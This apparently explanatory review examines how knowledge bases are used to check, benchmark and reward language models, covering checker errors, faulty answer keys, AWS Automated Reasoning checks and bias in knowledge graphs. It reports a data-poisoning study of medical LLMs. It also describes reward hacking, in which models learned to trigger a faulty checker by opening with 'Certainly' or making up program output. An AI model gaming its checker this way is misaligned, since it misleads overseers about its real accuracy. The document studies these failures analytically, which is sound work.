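In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a checker on models trained with deliberate misinformation. They replaced 0.001% of the text in a popular training dataset with false medical statements. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as normal models on standard medical benchmarks.

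Comparing the models' outputs with biomedical knowledge graphs worked much better than the benchmarks. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. Since F1 combines precision and recall, the two figures also give the precision:

0.857 × 0.919 / (2 × 0.919 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

About one in five of the outputs the program flagged was therefore harmless. Some of these false alarms may have been true claims missing from the graphs.

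The precision would be much lower for a model that rarely makes harmful claims. If half the outputs in the test were harmful, the program must have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, if only 20 of a model's next 1,000 outputs were harmful, the program would catch about 18 of those and wrongly flag about 221 harmless ones.

A checker of this kind also cannot detect what a model leaves out. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that looked for drug interactions in real patients' medication lists. The standard method, using databases such as Micromedex, found 280 relevant interactions, while GPT-4 found 80. FAITH would have had no claim to score for an interaction that GPT-4 left out.

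### True claims missing from the knowledge base

FAITH leaves out claims with unmatched terms, which keeps a true claim about a new drug from getting a low score but does the same for a false claim about a drug the model invented. A link missing from the knowledge base can also lower a true claim's score, so a developer who withholds low-scoring answers may withhold correct ones.

Most knowledge bases rarely record that something is false, so a checker needs a rule for deciding when a claim contradicts them. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga et al., 2016) describes one such rule, the partial completeness assumption. If a knowledge base gives any value for a property of an entity, the checker assumes that it gives all of them. This works for birthplaces, since a person has only one. But if the knowledge base lists only one of Barack Obama's two daughters, the checker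 will reject a true claim that the other is his daughter. If it lists neither, the checker will neither accept nor reject the claim.

Such gaps were common in 2016. Wikidata recorded a father for only 2% of the people in it, and DBpedia had 6 of the 35 winners of the Dijkstra Prize, a computer science award. Galárraga and colleagues trained a program to predict where a knowledge base was complete, and for some relations its predictions of completeness were always correct. A checker could use the closed-world assumption for those relations and the open-world assumption for the rest.

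*MedRAGChecker* (2026) shows how much a knowledge graph's coverage can affect a model's apparent accuracy. It describes a checker that combines a claim's support in the retrieved text with its support in a knowledge graph. One graph, built for finding new uses for existing drugs, covered 62.7% of the claims, while another covered 94.2%. The first graph gave a measured rate of hallucination (false or unsupported claims) 9.0 percentage points higher, with the rest of the checker unchanged. When a claim was outside the graph, weak scores still influenced the verdict.

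With the larger graph, the combined checker did better than a version that used only the text. Where the two disagreed, human annotators sided with the combined checker 69.8% of the time.

Text-based checkers have the same problem with missing evidence. *LLMpedia* (2026) has language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, then checks the claims against outside sources. Its checker labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient", and is told to choose "refuted" only if a source states something incompatible with the claim. Without this instruction, a language model acting as the checker tends to treat missing evidence as a contradiction and labels too many claims "refuted".

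*LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims from the project. As the articles moved from the starting subjects to more obscure ones, the share of claims that the checker could confirm fell from 94% to 56%. The share it found false stayed below 2%, and the rest were unverifiable. *LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model did not make more false claims about obscure subjects, but the figures do not establish this, because the model's accuracy on the most obscure subjects could be from 56% to more than 98%, depending on how many unverifiable claims were true.

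### Who is right when they disagree

When a checker rejects a claim, either the model or the knowledge base may be wrong. The more accurate the model is, the more likely the error is in the knowledge base.

Let a be the share of the model's claims that are true, e the error rate of the relevant facts in the knowledge base, and c the coverage, the share of claims on which it has something to say. Suppose that each claim answers a question with one correct answer, that the checker rejects any claim that differs from the knowledge base, and that the errors are independent. Then, as a share of all the model's claims:

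- the checker correctly accepts c × a × (1 − e)
- it falsely rejects c × a × e, because the model is right and the knowledge base is wrong
- it correctly rejects c × (1 − a) × (1 − e), because the model is wrong and the knowledge base is right
- both are wrong about c × (1 − a) × e
- the checker declines to judge 1 − c.

If both are wrong, the checker falsely accepts the claim only if they give the same wrong answer. If s is the chance of this, the rate of false acceptance is c × (1 − a) × e × s. Leaving out the rare cases where both are wrong, the share of disagreements in which the model is right is

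a × e / (a × e + (1 − a) × (1 − e))

The table shows what happens to 10,000 covered claims if 5% of the facts in the knowledge base are wrong:

| Who is right | Model that is right 98% of the time | Model that is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 9,310 | 6,650 |
| Only the model | 490 | 350 |
| Only the knowledge base | 190 | 2,850 |
| Neither | 10 | 150 |

The 98% model is right in 490 of its 680 disagreements with the knowledge base (about 72%), and the 70% model is right in 350 of 3,200 (about 11%). The knowledge base is therefore usually right when it contradicts the weaker model but usually wrong when it contradicts the stronger one. When a model and the knowledge base are equally accurate (a = 1 − e), each is equally likely to be right in a disagreement.

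Even so, the checker can be useful with the stronger model. If a developer withholds every claim the checker rejects, almost all of the remaining claims are true, but the withheld claims include 490 true ones and at least 190 false ones. For drug doses, that could be worthwhile. But if the developer replaces the model's answer with the knowledge base's whenever the two differ, accuracy falls from 98% to 95%, because every answer now matches the knowledge base. For the weaker model, the same replacement would raise accuracy from 70% to 95%.

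Low coverage can let through many more false claims than errors in the knowledge base do. Suppose the knowledge base covers 60% of the stronger model's 10,000 claims, and the model is equally accurate on covered and uncovered claims. Of the model's 200 false claims, the checker catches at least 114, approves at most 6 where the knowledge base has the same error, and cannot check the other 80. If the developer instead treats claims missing from the knowledge base as false, the checker also catches those 80, but it rejects another 3,920 true claims.

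The accuracy of both the model and the knowledge base varies by subject. Most of a checker's rejections could therefore be wrong when the claims are about Shakespeare but right when they are about drug interactions.

In *Evaluating Class Membership Relations in Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models* (2024), Allen and Groth asked an early 2024 version of GPT-4 whether entities belonged to particular classes, and an annotator investigated the cases where it disagreed with a knowledge graph. The graph was at fault in 40.9% of these cases, because a class assignment was either incorrect (24.9%) or missing (16.0%). In another 29.1%, the entity's description had too little information for GPT-4 to classify it properly. These results do not test the formula, because the study counts missing facts as errors, but they show that developers should not assume that every disagreement is the model's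 fault.

### When the checker looks up the wrong entry

The error rate e in the formula has to include mistakes in looking up facts as well as in the facts themselves. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) had GPT-4.1 write facts about Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War. Their program then looked for 76 of these facts in Wikidata. It confirmed 36, found 26 apparent contradictions, found no matching statement for 13, and could not handle the relation in one.

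Inspection of the 26 contradictions showed that 24 were false alarms, in which GPT-4.1 was right. For example, the program had matched "Hamlet" to the 1948 film, so it rejected the claim that Shakespeare wrote the play. Wikidata wasn't wrong in such cases either. The program rejected 24 of the 60 true claims that it either confirmed or contradicted, so the effective value of e was 40%.

Garrido-Merchán and Puente put the model's accuracy at 96.8% (60 out of 62), counting the 24 false alarms as correct and leaving out the 13 missing facts. The missing facts were spread unevenly. The program confirmed nearly all the years of birth and death but none of the nine claims about who influenced whom, which they attribute to gaps in Wikidata. The sample is small and covers only famous subjects, and a better matching program would probably remove most of the false alarms.

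Matching is difficult in medicine too. In the audit of GutBrainIE described earlier, about 91.5% of the links from research abstracts to the UMLS and other vocabularies were correct. A triple needs two such links, so if errors were independent, about 16% of triples would have at least one wrong link before the checker compared any facts.

### Errors that the checker cannot see

The calculation so far assumes that errors in the model and the knowledge base are independent. If both contain the same error from a common source, as described earlier, the checker will not flag it.

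Take the model that is right 98% of the time. Out of 10,000 covered claims, it makes 200 false ones. With independent errors, the knowledge base is also wrong about only 10 of these. Suppose instead that it contains the same mistake for 100 of them, because both the model and the knowledge base copied from Wikipedia. The accuracy of each is unchanged, but the results are different:

| | Independent errors | Half the model's errors shared |
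|---|---|---|
| Claims that the checker rejects | 680 to 690 | 500 |
| False claims that it rejects | 190 to 200 | 100 |
| False claims that it accepts | 0 to 10 | 100 |
| True claims that it rejects | 490 | 400 |

The ranges depend on whether the model and the knowledge base give the same wrong answer by chance. If they share errors, a developer would see fewer rejections and might conclude that the model had improved, although the checker was now missing half of the model's false claims. Examining the rejected claims would not reveal the problem, because the checker accepts the shared errors. Finding them would require checking a sample of the accepted claims against other sources.

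The problem is worst when a developer uses the same knowledge base to ground a model and to check it. If the model repeats every retrieved fact faithfully, the checker accepts every answer, including the 5% that are wrong. The checker can still catch a model that misreads the facts or adds its own, but it has no independent source to check the facts against.

Zhou and colleagues did something similar in one experiment. When an answer had a low FAITH score, they retrieved relevant information from the medical knowledge graph and had GPT-4o answer again. FAITH scores rose, but some increase was to be expected because the new answers drew on the kind of information FAITH uses for scoring. GPT-4o also answered more exam questions correctly, which is better evidence because the answer key did not come from FAITH. Neither result would show whether GPT-4o had also picked up wrongly merged concepts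 or other faults from the UMLS.

### Disagreements about meaning

A model's output and a knowledge base can also conflict even when both are factually correct. Two people who argue about whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable may know the same things about tomatoes but use the words differently. Philosophers call this a metalinguistic disagreement.

In *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, Allen and Groth (2025) looked for such cases in 250 Wikidata triples, each paired with the opening text of a related Wikipedia article. They gave nine language models the text and asked whether the triple was true, and why. When a model rejected a triple, GPT-4o judged from the model's explanation whether the disagreement was about the meaning of a term.

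On average, the nine models rejected 24.6% of the triples. Disagreements about meaning accounted for 9.7% of the triples, or about 40% of all rejections. The best model, GPT-4o, rejected 26 triples, 10 of them over meaning, while a small Mistral model rejected 126, 66 of them over meaning.

One disputed triple stated that James II of England was "followed by" Mary II. Claude 3 Haiku rejected it because Mary had replaced James after he was deposed, and it took "followed by" to imply a direct succession. It also rejected "chocolate, made from material, sugar" on the grounds that sugar is an additive, not a primary ingredient. Both verdicts depend on how broadly one reads the relation, though the second also looks like a simple oversight, since the text mentioned that people add sugar to make sweet chocolate.

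Allen and Groth caution that nobody checked GPT-4o's classifications, and that some of the supposed disagreements about meaning may be hallucinations or misreadings. The weakest model's much higher rate supports the second point, because a model that often misreads text will probably also give strange definitions. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may be different now.

The distinction still matters because the two kinds of disagreement need different fixes. Correcting a false fact in the knowledge base, or giving the model the right one, resolves a factual disagreement. Neither would help with James II, because the model already had the relevant facts. Wikidata's editors could instead define "followed by" more clearly, or a developer could include the definition in the prompt. A checker that compares only triples cannot distinguish the two kinds of disagreement and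 counts both against the model.

### Checking against formal rules

Some checkers compare an answer with rules instead of individual facts. Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, used this method to check queries that GPT-4 wrote to answer questions from an insurance database. In the database's schema, an agent sells a policy, so their program rejected queries in which the policy sold the agent. It then sent GPT-4 an explanation of the mistake and prompted it for a new query, up to three times.

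This raised accuracy from 54% to about 73%, and the system answered "I don't know" in another 8% of cases. The program checked only whether a query fitted the schema, so if the database named the wrong agent for a policy, a valid query would return the wrong name.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a more general system called Automated Reasoning checks, as part of its Bedrock service for running AI models. Customers upload a document such as a staff handbook, and language models turn it into a "policy" made of logical rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example:

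```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12))
    eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

It means that a full-time employee who has worked for more than 12 months is eligible for parental leave. Suppose an employee who has worked full-time for 18 months asks a chatbot about parental leave, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. Several language models translate the question and answer into logic, and a program called a solver tests whether the claim follows from the rules. The main results it can give are:

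| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules prove the claim |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false, depending on further conditions |
| Impossible | The user's statements, or the rules, contradict each other |
| Translation ambiguous | The language models disagreed about what the text means |

Here the result is "valid". AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow the customer's rules and domain knowledge. The guarantee covers only the rules as they are written in the policy. If the company raises the requirement to 24 months and nobody updates the policy, the system will still label the answer "valid" and cite the old rule as proof, although the employee is no longer eligible.

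Incomplete rules cause a different problem. If the employee has worked for only eight months, the rule above does not apply. The answers "you are eligible" and "you are not eligible" are both merely satisfiable, because the rule states who qualifies but does not exclude everyone else. To rule out "you are eligible", the company has to add that nobody else qualifies. This is the open-world assumption again, which avoids a false rejection but leaves the question open.

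A policy can also lack a variable for something important. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If the policy has a rule about doctors' notes but no variable for whether a note is genuine, the system may find the claim valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as text it couldn't translate, and AWS advises customers to treat such text as a warning.

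*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) makes the same point about programs that check diagrams of arguments. Such a program can reliably find duplicate labels or circular arguments, but it doesn't check properties that the schema doesn't declare.

The translation into logic can fail too. Customers choose what share of the language models must agree on a translation before the system relies on it. A higher threshold catches more ambiguous cases, but it doesn't help if all the models mistranslate the text in the same way. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes ARC, a system by Bayless and colleagues that also uses language models to translate text and then checks its logic. In their tests ARC was more than 99% sound, meaning it almost never accepted a statement that did not follow from the policy. This is strong evidence that translation can work well, but the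 tests did not measure whether the policies were correct.

According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, each new policy comes with a report that scores how much of the source document the policy covers and how accurately the policy represents it. The report links every rule to the sentences it came from, so a human resources manager can review the policy without knowing formal logic. The report compares the policy only with the handbook, so an error in the handbook itself will still pass.

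## Benchmarks and training signals taken from a knowledge base

Developers also use knowledge bases to grade models and to reward them during training. In both cases, a program compares a model's answer with a stored one and scores it. A false entry can change which model ranks highest or what a model learns.

### Wrong answers in the key

Researchers usually test systems that answer questions from a knowledge graph on published question sets, each with an answer key. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 of these sets by hand. Two reviewers judged each question and settled their disagreements by discussion. On average, only 57% of a set's questions were correct. These are some of the results:

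| Question set | Knowledge base | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBaseQA | Freebase | 99% |
| CSQA | Wikidata | 65% |
| QALD-9 | DBpedia | 62% |
| WebQSP | Freebase | 52% |
| CWQ | Freebase | 49% |
| Dynamic-KGQA | YAGO | 45% |
| SimpleDBpediaQA | DBpedia | 43% |
| GrailQA | Freebase | 30% |
| MetaQA | A graph about films | 20% |

The reviewers checked 100 questions from WebQSP, 300 from CWQ and about 60 from each of the others, so most of these figures could be off by 10 points or more. WebQSP and CWQ matter most, because about 30 papers between 2023 and 2025 used one or both to test new systems. The two sets also share flaws, since CWQ's questions are more complex versions of WebQSP's.

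Some benchmark answer keys are wrong. WebQSP gives 2005 as the answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" Others are out of date, such as one that names Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Freebase, the source of that answer, closed the same year, so nobody updates it. Other keys are incomplete. One question in Dynamic-KGQA asks for an American actress known for a film in which she also starred, and the only accepted answer is Lindsay Lohan, although many other actresses fit the description.

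The reviewers also marked down questions that nobody could answer properly. One asks what George Wilson does for a living, without specifying which one. FreeBaseQA avoided most of these problems, but its questions are so easy that GPT-4o answered 90% of them without a knowledge graph.

Errors in the graphs can explain only part of these results. In the DBpedia sample described earlier, 85% of the facts were correct, but only 43% of the questions in one DBpedia set and 62% in the other were correct. Many of the errors must have arisen when people or programs turned triples into questions. For example, one answer key lists Chelsea Clinton as the person married to Bill Clinton's daughter. Chelsea is the daughter, so whoever wrote the key seems to have left out the last step, which was to look up her husband.

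Strict marking adds further mistakes. Most of these tests require an exact match, so "Australian dollar" is marked wrong if the answer key has "AUD". On a new set of questions from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 45% to 54% when a second model could accept answers that meant the same thing as the key.

The new set has 10,787 questions drawn from Wikidata. A language model wrote each question with a SPARQL query, and a program kept the question only if the query returned the same answer from Wikidata. The researchers checked 300 questions and found 289 (96%) correct. Others can rerun the queries to find answers that have changed. However, the queries test only whether an answer agrees with Wikidata, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that errors and gaps in Wikidata can carry over into the questions.

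### Current answers marked wrong

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how often old answer keys cause correct answers to be marked wrong in five popular tests of factual knowledge. None of the five comes from a knowledge graph, but any fixed key can go out of date in the same way. SelfAware, released in 2023, includes a question about the world's most populous country, and its key still lists China, although India has overtaken it.

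The researchers picked out questions whose answers change over time. In July 2025, their program searched the web for current answers and compared these with the keys and with answers from eight models. The last two columns show how often a model gave the current answer and the key marked it wrong, as a share of the time-sensitive questions:

| Test | Released | Keys out of date | GPT-4o mini | Llama 2 7B |
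|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 20% | 15% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 17% | 9% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 24% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 23% | 11% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 22% | 15% |

The BoolQ figure is hard to believe, because random answers to its yes-or-no questions would disagree with the answer key only about half the time. Errors by the search program may explain part of the disagreement. When people reviewed a sample of the program's answers, about 10% did not match the evidence it had found.

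Jiang and colleagues suggest that old answer keys penalize newer models more because these models have more up-to-date knowledge. That is plausible, but the two models with the highest rates overall, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 14B, were also used in the search program, GPT-4o mini to extract answers from the pages and Qwen to determine whether to search further. Their answers may have matched the "current" ones partly because the same models had helped to produce them.

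The effect on a model's total score is also smaller than the table suggests. If a tenth of a test's questions were time-sensitive and the key wrongly penalised 20% of the answers to them, the total would fall by 2 percentage points.

An old benchmark can also supply the outdated fact to the model. BoolQ, for example, includes a passage with each question. Qwen2.5 7B agreed with the current answers 2.7 points more often than with the key when it wasn't given the passages, but 12.2 points less often when it was. Scoring by the key would reward a model for trusting an outdated passage and penalize it for giving the current answer.

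### What a perfect model would score

As with checkers, let a be the model's accuracy, e the key's error rate and s the chance that two wrong answers match. If the errors are independent, the model's score is

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e × s

A perfect model has a = 1, which removes the second term, so it scores only 1 − e. With a key that is 5% wrong, three models might do as follows:

| Model | True accuracy | Score |
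|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 95% |
| Errors unrelated to the key's | 98% | About 93% |
| Repeats every error in the key | 95% | 100% |

Independent errors in the answer key shrink the gaps between models' scores but do not usually change their order. Shared errors can reverse the order, as in the table, where the least accurate model comes first. This is more likely to matter when the best models all answer more than 95% of questions correctly, because the differences between them are then smaller than the key's error rate.

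A score well above 1 − e is therefore suspicious. RoG, one of the question-answering systems described earlier, scored 76.8% on WebQSP, although only 52% of the questions in the audit were sound. If the audit's sample was typical, RoG matched the key on at least half of the faulty questions:

(0.768 − 0.52) / 0.48 ≈ 0.52

Some of these matches were probably correct answers that matched an incomplete key. But RoG and WebQSP's key both take their facts from Freebase, so RoG can also be marked correct for repeating an outdated fact.

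### Rewarding a model for following the graph

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. It works well in mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) applied it to medicine, using a graph built from the UMLS.

They produced their questions with a method from *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (Dedhia, Kansal and Jha, 2025). The method follows a path through the graph, which can be a single triple, such as (aspirin, may treat, myocardial infarction), or several linked triples. A language model then writes a multiple-choice question about a patient, and answering it requires the facts on the path. The answer key contains both the correct option and the path.

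A model called Qwen3 14B first learned to imitate worked solutions to 19,660 questions. It then attempted 5,000 more, and a program scored each attempt in two parts. Choosing the correct option earned 0.1 and choosing any other cost 1. The second part depended on whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the entities on the path:

path reward = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two terms match

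Coverage is the share of the path's terms that appear in the reasoning, so the maximum is 1.5. (The program reduced the reward for repetitive text.) These are the possible totals at the extremes:

| Reasoning | Chooses the keyed option | Chooses another option |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions every term on the path | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Mentions none of them | 0.1 | −1 |

A model could therefore get a higher reward for mentioning the whole path and choosing the wrong option (0.5) than for choosing the right option for other reasons (0.1). The formula also counts entities but not relations, so a model that wrote that aspirin causes heart attacks would get the same path reward as one that wrote that aspirin treats them.

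The method still raised accuracy on 3,675 new questions to 83.6%, compared with 76.0% for a model that had only imitated solutions. The training questions used paths of up to three triples, but the gain was largest (11.1 points) on questions with paths of five. On the longer paths, the model also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were leading models when the study came out in January 2026.

Most of the gain came without the path reward. In tests with a smaller model, imitation alone gave 70.9% accuracy, adding a reward for the chosen option raised this to 79.5%, and adding the path reward brought it to 82.2%. Some combinations of rewards lowered accuracy, which fell to 55.2% when Kansal and Jha also rewarded orderly-looking reasoning and similarity to a model solution.

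Kansal and Jha took the training questions, rewards and test questions from the same graph for consistency. If the graph contains a false triple, a model that has learned it scores higher, and a model such as GPT-5.2 scores lower if it gives the correct answer. The results cannot show how often this happened. The trained model was right on 82.0% of the test questions that shared no triples with its training questions, which is some evidence against simple memorisation. But it could still have learned the graph's general patterns, such as which kinds of drug it links to which kinds of disease.

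One of the published sample answers contains a kind of false statement that the reward formula does not penalise. The question concerns a 17-year-old cancer patient, and the correct option is about the risk that some steroids pose in pregnancy. The trained model chose that option, but wrote in its reasoning that she was "not yet of childbearing age".

### Why the best policy repeats the graph's errors

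Researchers call a model's way of choosing its answers its policy. Take the simplest reward, which pays 1 for the answer in the graph and 0 for anything else. If the model gives the graph's answer to a question with probability p, its average reward for that question is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

This is highest when p = 1. The true answer does not appear in the formula, so the best policy is the same whether or not the graph is right. If a share e of the graph's answers are wrong, the best policy gives all of those wrong answers and still earns the full reward, although it is right only 1 − e of the time. A policy that always gives the true answer earns only 1 − e.

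The reward used by Kansal and Jha has the same property. To get the maximum of 1.6, a model must choose the option that the answer key marks correct and mention every entity on the path, including any that are there by mistake, for example because the UMLS wrongly merged two diseases.

Training does not always reach the best policy. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times. It then compares each reward with the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the graph is wrong about a question and the model answers it eight times:

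- If the model gives the true answer every time, every reward is 0. No answer is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the question.
- If it gives the graph's false answer once, that answer scores 2.6 and each of the seven true ones scores −0.4. The false answer becomes more likely.

A model is therefore more likely to learn an error if it already assigns the false answer a high probability. Multiple-choice questions make errors easier to learn, because the false answer is one of only four options and the model will sometimes pick it.

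As with grounding, longer paths are more likely to include a false triple. Kansal and Jha suggest extending their method to any field with a structured graph, from organic chemistry to case law. Many fields have no curated graph, so developers might build one automatically. In *GraphMERT*, Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built one from diabetes research papers and measured its factual accuracy at 69.8%, compared with 40.2% for a graph built by a language model. If errors were independent, only about a third of three-step paths in their graph would be correct (0.698³ ≈ 0.34). Automatic cleaning raised the graph's accuracy to 76.9%, but more than half of such paths would still contain an error.

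### When training tolerates errors

A checker that makes random mistakes is much less harmful than a graph with a fixed error. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of true answers and wrongly accepts 10% of false ones, and decides afresh each time. A true answer then earns 0.9 on average and a false one 0.1, so the best policy is still to give the true answer. The difference between the two is

J = 1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate

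Rad and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, predicted that random errors mainly slow learning while J is above zero. At zero the reward carries no information, and below zero it favours false answers. Their experiments on programming tasks found the boundary at zero, as predicted.

A high overall J can hide errors in a knowledge base. If 5% of the answers in the key to a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong, the checker rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 5% of incorrect ones, so J is 0.9. But J is 1 on the questions whose key is correct and −1 on the others, where more training makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer.

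The most encouraging experiments used random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and randomly reversed the test results for some groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within 1 percentage point of the score from training without errors, and at 30% it was within about 2 points. At 40% and above, it dropped substantially. Results varied between training runs, so the true loss at 20% could be almost 3 points.

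The researchers drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem, so a verdict that was wrong once would often be right the next time. They point out that this does not represent a checker with persistent blind spots. A knowledge base with a false triple has such a blind spot. When they replaced the tests with language models acting as judges, the results depended heavily on the judge. The best score was 0.87 with a large judge and 0.70 with a small one, compared with 0.90 for real tests. They ran each judge only once.

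*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied fixed errors, which are closer to those in a knowledge base. It began with an earlier finding that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from an answer key in which every answer was supposedly wrong as from a correct one. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

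After the correct answers were removed, training on the remaining wrong ones gave accuracy 8 to 10 points lower than training on a clean answer key. This was no better than rewarding the model only for formatting its answer correctly. When 10% of the key was wrong, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Several improved training methods, including some designed to correct for errors, did not help.

The researchers also tested the effect of real human mistakes, using a dataset for turning plain-language questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of its 600 examples, or 62%. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

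The wrong mathematical answers came from the same kind of model as the one being trained, so it was already likely to give them. It earned much higher rewards from the wrong key than from the clean one, as the GRPO example would suggest. But the example does not explain why random numbers, which a model would rarely guess, harmed accuracy even more, pushing it below its level before training.

These studies tested models on new problems with correct answer keys, so they measured damage to general skill but not how often a model repeated the specific wrong answers it had learned. This gap may not matter much in mathematics, because few users will ask about the exact problems the model learned incorrectly. But a medical model's users may well ask about the drug in a false triple, so a small drop in average accuracy could hide the errors that matter most to them.

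### Errors that a model can exploit

Some errors in a checker do far more damage than their frequency suggests, because a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a certain format also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format.

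Wrongly accepting answers was more serious. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, the models soon got nearly every answer accepted and stopped improving. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", they learned to begin with that word and reached only mediocre performance. When the word was "python", performance collapsed, and the models learned to write what looked like a Python program and then make up its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports an accuracy of 0.6% in that experiment, compared with 85.6% for a faultless checker.

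Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that their structure matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, errors that a model can trigger can make it stall or collapse, and wrong answers in an answer key gradually reduce accuracy. This explains much of the apparent conflict between Plesner's results and those of Zhu and Kang. The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

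Qwen's mathematical results are also difficult to interpret. In one experiment, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a popular mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. One possibility is that the test was in the model's earlier training data, since the model could reconstruct 55% of the problems from the first 60% of their text. Training with rewards may then have brought out memorized answers, which would make almost any reward appear effective.

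A false triple usually affects only the questions that depend on it, whereas a loophole in how a program compares answers with the graph can inflate a model's score on every question. Kansal and Jha's path reward may have such a loophole, because a model could list likely medical terms without reasoning about them. The penalty for repetition and the requirement to match at least two terms make this harder, and the improved test scores suggest that listing terms did not become the model's main strategy.

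Developers can close a loophole by changing the program, but in the studies Gupta and Joshi surveyed, the only remedy that worked for wrong answer keys was to check the answers again. For a reward taken from a knowledge base, that means auditing the facts behind the training questions before training begins.

### From nouns for people to image labels

A knowledge base can also pass on categories or associations that are not false but that people should not use. WordNet, a database of English words from Princeton University, groups synonyms and arranges the groups from broad to narrow. Like any large dictionary, it includes insults, and an entry can accurately record that English speakers use a certain slur for a person.

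ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs for training image-recognition systems, takes its categories from WordNet's nouns. For each noun, its creators collected pictures from the web and paid online workers to confirm that the pictures matched. This worked well for nouns like "strawberry", but with nouns for people it attached insults to photographs of real individuals. It also produced labels that nobody could judge from a picture, such as "debtor".

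In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang and colleagues (2019) reviewed all 2,832 categories for people. They filtered out the offensive ones, which were more than half, and those that people could not easily picture, leaving at most 158. They also proposed ways to balance the gender, skin colour and age of the people shown in the remaining categories.

The direct effect on most image-recognition systems was probably small. Developers usually train on a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which are for people (bridegroom, ballplayer and scuba diver), and all three passed the review. But an ordinary audit that checked whether each WordNet entry was true would not have found the problem in the full collection. It would have approved the insults as accurate records of how people speak, when the mistake was to use those records as a list of things visible in a photo.

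### Stereotypes in ConceptNet and Wikidata

ConceptNet is a knowledge graph of everyday knowledge, such as that people use umbrellas in the rain. Much of it comes from volunteers, whose entries also reflect their prejudices. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi et al., 2021) takes its title from one such association. An entry like this is hard to judge as true or false, because some lawyers are dishonest and many people associate the two ideas. But a program that treats the entry as common sense will apply it to every lawyer.

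They used language classifiers to label statements about groups defined by gender, religion, profession and place of origin as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. They measured how often the statements about each group were favourable or unfavourable, and how much this varied between groups. The differences between groups were large in ConceptNet. However, these classifiers judge tone, so they could label a true statement about a war in someone's country as unfavourable.

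The researchers then tested COMET, a language model that others had trained on ConceptNet to produce new common-sense statements, and found that it also had these biases. COMET can write about subjects that ConceptNet does not cover, so a stereotype can spread beyond the original triples. Retraining COMET after removing biased triples reduced the biases but also lowered the quality of its statements.

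Resources that record facts about individuals can have a similar effect. *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings* (Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues, 2019) studied embeddings made from Wikidata and Freebase. Programs use such embeddings to predict missing facts. The embeddings in the study linked men more strongly with being bankers and women with being homekeepers. Even if every fact behind this pattern is correct, a program does harm when it uses the pattern to guess the occupation of someone whose entry does not list one.

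*The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022) traces social bias in knowledge graphs to who contributes, to the contributors' own prejudices and to the programs that extract facts from text. It found only 18 publications on the subject. *On Knowledge in AI* (Kraft, 2025) describes Wikidata's community as mostly male and centred on the West, and reports that adding knowledge from Wikidata to language models does not make them free of bias. The latter finding counts against the hope that explicit facts will correct the prejudices a model learns from text.

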